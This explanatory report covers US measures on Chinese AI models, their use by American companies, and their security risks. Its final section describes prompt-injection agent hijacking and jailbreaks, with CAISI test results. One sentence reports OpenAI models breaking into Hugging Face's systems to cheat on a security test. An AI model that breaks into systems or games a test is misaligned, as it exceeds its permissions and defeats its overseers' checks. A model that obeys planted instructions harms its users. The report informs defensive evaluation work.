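# Restrictions on Chinese AI Models in the United States: Bans, Lesser Measures and Sanctions on Specific Companies

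## What are Chinese AI models, and what has the United States done about them so far?

Chinese AI models are artificial intelligence systems developed by companies in China. Those at issue in Washington are mostly large language models, which answer questions, write computer code and do clerical work on written instructions. Many of the best-known ones are free to download, and American companies have adopted them because they work well enough and cost less than the models of OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading American developers. Since early 2025, officials and members of Congress have argued over how to respond. Some want to restrict the models because they come from China, while others would limit particular uses or punish particular companies for what they have done. By late November 2026, the federal government had ordered its civilian agencies to remove one developer's products but had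 not restricted private users.

### The developers and the terms

Five developers matter most. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, became famous in 2025 with its R1 model. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes Kimi. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes GLM, and MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes models including M2. StepFun, a smaller Shanghai company, is mentioned mainly in American accusations.

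A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. According to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a business can then adapt the model to its own data, run it on servers it controls and keep using it even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. Many people call these models "open-source", though developers rarely publish the training data as well. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access, often through an API, which lets software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. Hosting means running a model on one's own or a cloud provider's computers and offering it to users. A derived model is one made by further training or modifying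 published weights.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher" without going through the same training, and is then faster and cheaper to run. The practice is common, but there is a dispute over industrial-scale distillation, in which a company uses fake accounts or proxies to get around a rival's access rules and collect a very large volume of its model's output. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, drew this distinction in July 2026. He defended "legitimate AI distillation" as part of open innovation and called the covert, large-scale kind unacceptable.

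### Four ways an American meets a Chinese model

The most direct way to use a Chinese model is through the developer's own app or API. Someone who types a question into DeepSeek's phone app sends it to DeepSeek's servers in China. Millions of Americans downloaded that app in 2025.

A user with suitable hardware can download the weights instead and run them privately. Hugging Face, an American company whose site distributes AI models, did so in July 2026, after OpenAI models had broken into its systems to cheat on a security test. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the company needed a model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The leading American models refused because the analysis meant sending them real attack commands, and their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own machines and finished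 in hours. None of the data went to Zhipu or had to leave Hugging Face's systems.

American cloud companies also host Chinese models for their customers. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen this way in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. A measure that cut off such payments or contracts would therefore not affect this arrangement.

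The remaining route is an American product built on a derived model, and the customer may not know that anything Chinese is involved. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot and sold the result under its own name. The public learned of the connection only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. (Airbnb's customised versions of Qwen are strictly derived models too, but Airbnb knows what it is running. A Cursor customer had no such advantage.)

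Engineers at DoorDash, the food delivery company, downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers.

### What a restriction can aim at

A government can target a country, a product, a use or an actor. The No Adversarial AI Act would target countries by barring every foreign adversary's models from federal computer systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A Senate bill, S.765, would target a single product by requiring executive agencies to remove the DeepSeek application and its successors, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. A rule against Chinese models in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, would target a use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of targeting actors when he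 wrote in July 2026 that for firms guilty of covert distillation amounting to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which no one may export American goods, software or technology without a licence.

A broad restriction applies to models because they come from China, regardless of what the developer has done. An actor-specific measure applies to a named company or person and is based on findings about them.

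Real measures are harder to classify. The order that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued against DeepSeek in 2026 looks actor-specific because it applies only to that company and its affiliates, but part of the department's reasoning would also apply to any other developer with servers in China. The order covers only the computer systems of federal civilian agencies. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the department's reasons include that DeepSeek keeps its servers in China and that Chinese law gives the state wide access to private companies' infrastructure. Other reasons, such as the security flaws that outside researchers found in DeepSeek's iPhone app, concern DeepSeek alone.

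### From DeepSeek R1 to the House report

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The company had trained it on less powerful chips and, by its own account, at a fraction of the cost of some competing models, yet R1 beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on several difficult tests. American governments first responded by restricting DeepSeek on their own equipment. Farrell (2026), in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*, reports that the Commerce Department barred it from government devices, the Navy told its members not to use it, and New York State banned it from state devices and networks. Texas and Virginia also restricted it. According to LexBlog's summary, Virginia's order covers state employees and contractors using state equipment, as well as anyone using a state-run wireless network. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also cover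 other Chinese models on state devices.

Inside the Trump administration some officials wanted much more than this. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four proposals from 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered a public advisory about threats from Chinese labs, which would have discouraged American companies from using their technology.
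- The White House considered an executive order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- In the summer of 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have turned its powers over technology supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation killed all four ideas. According to Axios, one influential official was Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who has since left. The account relies on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to requests for comment, so the details deserve some caution. But the account fits later events, since two of the four ideas, the Entity List and the advisory, returned in some form within about a year.

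Congress acted first, passing a narrow law in December 2025 against the use of DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. In April 2026, two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, and Kratsios accused China of taking American labs' intellectual property on an "industrial scale".

Moonshot then announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and said it would release the model's weights on 27 July. One independent index ranked the model third in the world and another ranked it second, although Moonshot said it still trailed the most powerful proprietary models. British and American government testers found it significantly less able to carry out cyberattacks than other frontier models (the most capable ones of the day). Within about a week of the announcement, Kratsios had accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American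 models, and Bessent had made his threat. Uren wrote on 24 July that the administration "seems certain" to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. That was a reasonable reading of the signals, but it has not come true. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found no such listing over distillation by mid-October.

Instead, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an advisory on 8 September. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), imposes no penalties. Its three main recommendations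 are that American AI companies detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence with one another. These offer little guidance to companies such as Airbnb or DoorDash on whether to keep using Qwen or Kimi.

The DHS order on DeepSeek, dated 24 July, became public on 19 October. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published their findings as *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees' chairmen argue that models would be harder to trace because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

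The committees also asked whether national strategy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones (Select Committee on the CCP, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts twelve recommendations. They include an American open-weight programme, an "AI bill of materials" identifying the models inside a product, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. None is binding unless Congress or the administration adopts it.

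### What is restricted today, and what is not

As of late November 2026, no general federal ban stopped private companies or individuals from using a Chinese model by any of the four routes. Reuters reported more broadly in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that officials had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action against Chinese AI companies". That is right about the private market, but it needs two qualifications as a description of everything the government has done.

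One measure is the DeepSeek order. Federal civilian agencies may not buy DeepSeek's products and must remove the ones they have, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, unless CISA grants an exception. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to ask for an exception. It is unclear from the notice whether the count began on 24 July, but if it did, the window closed about four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. The order does not cover national security systems. It also does not apply to private businesses or individuals, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports.

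The order applies to no Chinese developer other than DeepSeek. Reuters had reported in September that a federal government website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. The order would not require anyone to take that model down.

The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, before the dispute over distillation. The list governs what Americans may send to a company, and Hugging Face was running Zhipu's GLM 5.2 a year and a half after the listing. This suggests that Axios overstates the effect of a listing when it says that one would effectively cut off American access without a licence.

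In November 2026, the US government also tightened China's supply of computing power by issuing rules to limit its remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rules affect how Chinese companies train and run their next models, but not Americans who already have the weights of the current ones.

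The administration's newest idea is milder than any that Axios described from 2025. Officials at the Treasury and at Kratsios's office have discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters. The plan would discourage companies from using the models by embarrassing them, without banning the models. Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the Select Committee and sponsors the No Adversarial AI Act, welcomed it as "an important step". It was unclear whether the plan had much support within the administration or would ever become a formal rule.

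## What do American companies gain from Chinese models, and what would they lose without them?

John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the two House chairmen investigating Chinese models, concede that American companies have good reasons to use them. In a letter to DoorDash on 31 July 2026, they listed "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization", according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). What a company would lose under a ban depends on what it uses these models for and whether an American model could do the same work at a price it could afford.

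### How much do Americans use them?

The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to the model they choose and publishes the totals in tokens. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Chinese models therefore received between 30 and 60 percent of American traffic on OpenRouter that month.

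Worldwide, the Chinese lead looks larger. *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports 34.25 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 9.17 trillion for American ones in the week of 3 August. A single week is a poor guide, since the American total had more than doubled from the week before and use of the top-ranked DeepSeek model had quadrupled. But Chinese models still led in October, when they took the top three places, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

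OpenRouter handles only about 1 to 2 percent of the world's tokens, according to a rough February estimate in TBPN Digest's *Chinese open source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026). Its data has two opposing biases, and nobody knows which is larger. Developers who want a closed model usually buy it directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which makes Chinese models look more popular on OpenRouter than they are overall. But OpenRouter also misses every company that runs a model on its own or rented servers, as Airbnb does with Qwen. For this reason, Uren reports, House investigators warn that router spending could "drastically understate" Chinese use.

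Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, more than any other country's, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), which reprints a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The House committees use the same percentage. The figure covers downloads worldwide, so it does not measure American use. It also counts an engineer who tries a model once and deletes it the same as a company that serves millions of customers from one copy.

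A survey by Y Combinator, a well-known American startup investor and training programme, covers companies more like those a ban would affect. Nearly half of the founders who answered used open-weight models in their products, according to a commentary for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. But the figure includes open-weight models from any country. The respondents also came from Y Combinator's own network, and Y Combinator cited the result in a letter opposing restrictions. The survey is decent evidence that young software companies rely on open-weight models, though only weak evidence of how many rely on Chinese ones.

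None of these figures measures what share of American companies' AI work or revenue depends on Chinese models. The best evidence of that is what a few companies have told investigators.

### What Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash do with them

Airbnb uses Qwen for high-volume, routine work. Besides the customer assistant, it runs a customised Qwen model that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, Prokerala reports. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). In November 2026, with the House inquiry under way, Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". The company may have switched some work to other models, or it may be measuring its use differently. Either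 way, Airbnb could probably keep its assistant without Qwen, but it would have to choose another model, adapt it to its support work and test it before letting it answer guests.

Anysphere is more exposed. It built Composer 2, its flagship coding model, on Moonshot's base model, which spared it the expense of training one from scratch. If it had to remove Moonshot's model, it would need another base model and would have to repeat its own training on top. Anysphere, which SpaceX has bought, also competes with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding tools. If a rule left it with only their models to build on, it would have to buy from its rivals on whatever terms they offered.

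DoorDash's automated code reviewer sends simpler work to Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. Andy Fang, a co-founder, said this let the company bring in open-weight models without lowering the quality of its code. In DoorDash's own tests, the pair performed better and cost less than the company's existing setup, which used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Some of the improvement may have come from Fable 5 rather than Kimi, because DoorDash changed the model for hard tasks at the same time. The test still supports the economic case for routing, in which a company keeps an expensive model for the work that needs it and uses cheaper models for the rest.

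DoorDash has also given the clearest account of what it would take to leave. It has deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, while most of the other uses could move almost immediately, Bot Mutiny reports. (A "family" is a set of related models, such as the various sizes of Qwen, and $5,000 is a small sum for a company of DoorDash's size, so the count of 25 makes the dependence sound heavier than it probably is.)

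American companies value Chinese models partly for the control they offer. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a congressional advisory commission, Lohn (2026) said that even major American companies choose Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet. Lohn, who works on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, regards Chinese competition as a threat, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the models' appeal. Researchers value the same control. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

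### Price and capability

*High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI* (Weber and Renbarger, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that alarmed Washington in July, costs about a third as much as the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It gives K3's launch price as $0.30 for input (the text a customer sends) and $15 for output (the text the model writes). By industry custom, such prices are per million tokens. The input price is very low compared with the output price and may be a discounted rate for text that the service has recently processed, in which case many customers would pay more.

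In Moonshot's own tests, K3 beat most other models overall, though not OpenAI's GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's Fable, and came first on some coding tasks. Developers choose which tests to publish, but the two independent rankings from July also placed K3 near the top. The best closed American models are still some months ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber ability (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). A gap of half a year matters to a company that needs the most advanced AI, but hardly matters to one that wants its refund requests summarised.

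K3's weights are free, but most companies would pay a cloud provider to run the model because it needs so much memory. Its 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters, take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than a single AI chip holds. Companies that run a model on their own modest hardware use a much smaller one.

American open-weight models include Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Reflection AI's Beam. The best of them ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking that the House committees consulted. These models need not cost more to run than Chinese ones, because anyone hosting an open-weight model pays mainly for computing, which depends on the model's size and design and the traffic it handles. A company that switched from a Chinese open-weight model to an American one of similar size would therefore lose some quality,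 but its monthly bill might hardly change. Switching to a closed American model would maintain or improve quality but cost more.

### What switching might cost a startup

Suppose a startup sells a tool that drafts replies to customers' emails. Each month it sends two billion tokens to Kimi K3 and gets 500 million back. At the launch price it pays $600 for input and $7,500 for output, a total of $8,100. A closed American model at three times the price would cost $24,300. The difference of $16,200 a month would cover another engineer, if one costs the company $15,000 a month.

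The startup also has to pay engineers to rewrite the instructions they had tuned to K3, test the new model on old cases and fix whatever depended on K3's particular behavior. DoorDash's two answers suggest that this work could take anywhere from two weeks for one engineer, the easy case below, to six months for two engineers, the hard case. In the hard case, the law lets the startup keep using K3 until the work is finished.

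| | Keeps Kimi K3 | Easy switch | Hard switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bill, first year | $97,200 | $291,600 | $194,400 |
| Engineering work | $0 | $7,500 | $180,000 |
| Total, first year | $97,200 | $299,100 | $374,400 |

The traffic and labour costs are invented, so the totals illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for a typical startup. In the easy case, nearly all of the extra cost comes from the price of the new model and recurs every year. In the hard case, most of the first year's extra cost is labour, which the startup pays for once. If the American model used a third fewer tokens for the same work, the monthly increase would fall by half, to $8,100. If an American open-weight model of similar size did the job well enough, the monthly bill might stay about the same, leaving only the cost of the move.

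Preparation also makes it easier to switch models. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises companies to keep an inventory of their models and a tested plan for replacing them. A startup that already tests two or three models side by side would find switching fairly easy.

### The two letters of July 2026

Two industry letters that appeared two days apart in July make different arguments, but some accounts merge them. Y Combinator signed both, which has added to the confusion.

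In the letter of 22 July, Y Combinator and 178 other startup founders and companies directly addressed losing access to foreign models, saying it would "function as a tax on intelligence". An American ban binds only Americans, so a startup in Berlin or São Paulo could keep using Kimi and undercut an American competitor that had to pay three times as much for similar work. The harm to a company would depend on how much of its spending goes to models. It could be serious for the email startup above, but a company that spends nearly all its money on salaries would hardly notice. Weber and Renbarger report that startup leaders from Y Combinator, Replit, Yelp and other companies were also forming a trade association, the Little Tech Alliance, to oppose a ban.

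Large companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir, made their case for open weights in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July. They argue that open weights let a business choose a model of the right size and price for each job, keep control of its data and avoid depending on a single supplier. They say competition then spreads beyond model developers to the companies that sell chips, hosting and applications. They concede that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

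The large companies' letter does not contain the word "China". Its signatories defend open weights in general, and some of them could accept a rule against Chinese models if American ones stayed unrestricted. Three of them, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI, make American open-weight models and might even gain customers from such a rule. The startups clearly opposed a ban aimed at Chinese models, but the large companies' letter is not evidence that all its signatories did.

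### Would a ban protect OpenAI and Anthropic?

Critics say a ban would shield OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper rivals at their customers' expense. Parker Conrad, chief executive of the software company Rippling, accused "politically-connected growth investors" of mobilising to protect their stake in Anthropic. Barry McCardel, who runs the data company Hex, spoke of "bad faith regulatory capture and rent seeking". Regulatory capture means that leading companies bend their industry's rules to their own advantage.

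The charge is sound as a prediction about money. Companies that lost Kimi or Qwen and found the American open-weight models too weak would buy more from the closed labs, whether or not anyone intended that. With fewer cheap alternatives, the labs would also have less reason to cut prices. Axios likewise notes that closed-model labs stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight models.

The evidence that the two labs sought a ban is much weaker. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that the company opposed a blanket ban. OpenAI added its name to the large companies' letter within days, according to a commentary by Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness", though the company has not explained how the national framework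 it wants would work.

The critics' strongest evidence is a prediction by Dean Ball, an OpenAI policy leader, about a measure short of a ban. He wrote that he expected the government to leave Chinese models legal but impose "large amounts of regulatory risk" on anyone who used them, through vague guidance from many agencies. Weber and Renbarger, who openly side with his critics, suggest that he may also have wanted this. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called the idea "completely unacceptable". Such guidance could send customers to closed American models much as a ban would, because a cautious legal department may drop a product that is merely under suspicion.

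Opponents of restrictions also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that host models, startups want cheap models, and companies such as Baseten and Fireworks earn money by hosting low-cost Chinese ones. A party's financial interest is a reason to check its argument, but supporters of restrictions have an argument that would hold even if OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist.

### The case against relying on cheap models

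The low prices of Chinese models may not reflect low costs. In their report, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner describe Chinese developers as running heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, counts central planning of where data centres go among the steps that lower the cost of training. He notes that developers who give their models' weights away have trouble earning money from them, so low training costs make the practice possible.

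If Chinese developers also copied American models, the competition would be even more uneven. American companies would have paid for much of the research, and Chinese companies would be selling a subsidised version of the result in the American market. This argument depends on allegations of distillation, which Chinese officials reject.

Buyers benefit from a subsidised product while the subsidy lasts, but it may drive out other suppliers, and the price could then go up. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told Smalley that Beijing was using state policy and capital to kill competition. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees a plan that Huawei has followed before: give the weights away, sell the services around them and control the dependence that results. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described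 a combination of cheap technology exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Those researchers are not part of the government's leadership, but the chairmen also cite an instruction from China's State Council, the country's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

Open weights make it harder for a developer to raise prices later. Once a model is released under a permissive licence, any cloud company can host it, and competition among hosts will keep the price near the cost of computing. The developer can raise the price of its own API but can't control what other hosts charge. It does control its next model, which it can keep closed, delay or release under stricter terms.

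Licences have already started to tighten. Moonshot released K3's weights under a new Kimi K3 License, according to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*, and the chairmen say that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 was less strict. It required companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, or 100 million monthly users, to display the model's name in their products. If companies above the $20 million line had to negotiate instead, the email startup could ignore the requirement, but a company as large as DoorDash would need Moonshot's consent, and a startup that grew past the line would have to bargain just when changing models would be hardest. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

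American developers of open-weight models would bear some of the loss. Lohn told the commission that American companies once led in both open and closed models but have lost the lead in open ones to China, whose low-cost alternatives "now undercut the market for U.S. AI services". The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that developers who want a model to download and modify increasingly start with a Chinese one. They then write tools for that model and learn its quirks, which makes it the natural choice for their next project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, calls the result a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage", according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

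This harm is real, but individual buyers have no reason to consider it. DoorDash saves money now by using Kimi, while the whole country is harmed later if an American developer never finds enough customers. This is a reasonable argument for some kind of government action, but it supports paying for American alternatives at least as well as it supports a ban, since a ban would make today's users pay to create a market for those alternatives.

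### How well does the Huawei comparison hold?

The chairmen use the comparison mainly to warn against delay. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that Huawei's and ZTE's equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it, and the $5 billion programme to remove it came only years later. The chairmen make a similar point about drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI. Their use had spread among police departments, farms and power companies before the federal government acted against new foreign-made drone models in December 2025.

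The comparison is a good account of how companies buy technology. A cheap, adequate product spreads through many separate, sensible decisions, while American suppliers offer nothing comparable at the price. Composer 2 also supports the chairmen's warning that models are harder to trace than equipment.

The comparison with telecoms equipment is much weaker on control. That equipment needs spare parts, repairs and software updates, which keep the supplier involved for years. Weights on an American server run without any help from the company that trained them. Moonshot cannot switch off Anysphere's copy of its base model, and Alibaba cannot stop Airbnb's summaries. A company that uses Moonshot's own API is more exposed, because Moonshot can cut it off or raise its price overnight. For companies that run the weights themselves, a Chinese developer or the Chinese government can only withhold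 improved versions. This still gives them leverage, because at the present pace of AI a model that nobody updates falls behind within months, but the customer has time to find another supplier.

Replacing Chinese models should also cost less than replacing Huawei's equipment. A carrier had to buy new equipment and send crews to install it at every site, whereas a company can load a different model onto the same servers and spend most of the money on testing and adjustment. The chairmen say that replacing models "can take months of work", while removing Huawei's equipment took years. The $5 billion figure for radio equipment therefore can't be used to estimate the cost for AI, and nobody has published a comparable figure for AI. The total could still be large if many companies resemble Anysphere more than Airbnb.

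Huawei's equipment still worked, and companies had to remove it because the US government decided it was too dangerous to keep. A Chinese model that an American company runs itself would also keep working unless the government ordered its removal. The comparison therefore supports deciding early, before more companies build on Chinese weights, but only if the security risks are great enough to justify removal at all. Data on price and market share can't establish that.

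### Could American open-weight models fill the gap?

American companies could probably replace Chinese models with American ones for much of their routine work. Sorting messages, summarising calls and answering simple questions do not require the best model, and a company can adapt a mid-ranking one to its own data. DoorDash's statement that it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately supports this, though it did not say whether the replacements would be open or closed. American companies also make small models. Hedlin notes that Meta's Muse Glimmer can run on a personal device.

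A ban would mainly hurt companies like Anysphere, which need the strongest base model they can legally modify, because six Chinese models outranked the best American one. Such a company could build on a weaker American model and try to make up the difference in its own training, or license a model from a closed lab that competes with it. Either option would cost money, while its foreign competitors could keep using the Chinese models.

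The ranking could change quickly if American companies decided to compete. They have more advanced chips than their Chinese rivals, and several of the richest signed the July letter. Recovering the cost of training is harder, because a company that gives its model away needs another source of income. Nvidia can sell chips, but a young company such as Reflection has no such business.

People who disagree about a ban agree that the United States needs good open-weight models of its own. The House chairmen recommend an American open-weight programme. Uren, writing about their report, expects companies to keep turning to China unless they have a good domestic alternative. The Manhattan Institute proposes legal protection (a "safe harbour") for open-weight developers who meet certain conditions. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic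 rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and let other countries lead in open ones.

The two sides disagree about whether a ban or better American models should come first. Supporters of restrictions could argue that American developers will not invest while subsidised Chinese models hold prices down, so a ban has to come first. But customers would then pay higher prices until better American models arrived, and the developers would have less reason to hurry. With no ban yet in place, companies such as DoorDash could move their simpler work as soon as a cheaper or better American model appeared, and a later restriction would disrupt much less. The risk in waiting is that companies will have more systems that are slow to replace, like the one that would take DoorDash six months.

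## What risks does an American user of a Chinese model take on?

The risks of using a Chinese model depend on how the user reaches it. A student who types a question into DeepSeek's phone app sends those words to China. A guest who writes to Airbnb's assistant, which also uses a Chinese model, does not, so the guest's only risk is how the model behaves. Researchers have measured several kinds of bad behaviour in Chinese models, including a tendency to follow a stranger's instructions and to write insecure code. Some people also fear that a developer has hidden something worse in the weights, which is possible but has not been shown.

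### Data sent to servers in China

A developer that runs a model on its own computers receives the full text of every request, including any material the model needs for its answer. A casual user may send one question, but a programmer who uses DeepSeek's API may send whole files of an employer's source code. An agent, which is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, sends whatever it reads along the way, such as emails and contracts.

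The House Select Committee on the CCP found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a firm the US government has designated a Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn of it. A Chinese company could hardly refuse a request, since Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Public evidence shows where users' data goes and who could demand it, but not that an intelligence agency has read anyone's prompts. The lack of a known case is weak reassurance, because the duty of secrecy means that one might not become public. The law also applies to Chinese developers that rent servers in places such as Singapore or Frankfurt, so moving the servers abroad would reduce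 the risk but not eliminate it.

None of this applies to a company that downloads the weights and runs them itself, because weights can't open a network connection. It also doesn't apply when an American cloud company runs the model, but the customer has to check who is running it. OpenRouter, for instance, may send a request to an American host or to the developer in China.

Some warnings overlook this distinction. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy, notes that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Zhipu's models. It concludes that Chinese systems may process millions of fragments of American code each day. The code would leak only if the requests went to Zhipu; if the toolmakers run the weights in America, no Chinese company receives it.

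### Agents that obey a stranger

Suppose the email startup from the previous section lets its tool read customers' messages and send replies without a human check. An attacker emails the startup and includes a line telling the model to forward the last fifty messages to an outside address. The model receives its owner's instructions and the attacker's email as one stream of text, and it may follow both. Security researchers call this agent hijacking. The attacker needs no connection to China. The weakness is in the model's weights, so it affects all four routes. The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

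In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. In the hijacking tests, agents worked in a simulated environment that contained malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those built on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login credentials.

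The number 12 is the ratio of the rate at which DeepSeek's agents obeyed planted instructions to the rate for American agents. It would be 12 whether those rates were 12% and 1% or 1.2% and 0.1%. To judge the danger, a company needs to know how often agents obey such instructions in its own kind of work.

CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Criminals benefit most from this weakness, but it also matters to a business that offers a model to the public, because a customer could make the company's assistant produce something harmful.

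Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation covered only one Chinese developer, so it could not support a claim about foreign AI in general, and a later result makes that claim harder to defend. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested agents in a simulated office with attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. Testers tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model and used the most effective one for each situation. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Hugging Face used this Zhipu model to investigate its break-in the same month.

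Public attacks are an easy test, however, because attacks written for a specific model can succeed where older ones fail, as CAISI found in earlier experiments. It therefore also used an automated system to search for new attacks on GLM-5.2. The model resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not as long as the closed American ones. The comparison models included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, so Chinese models differ a good deal on this risk.

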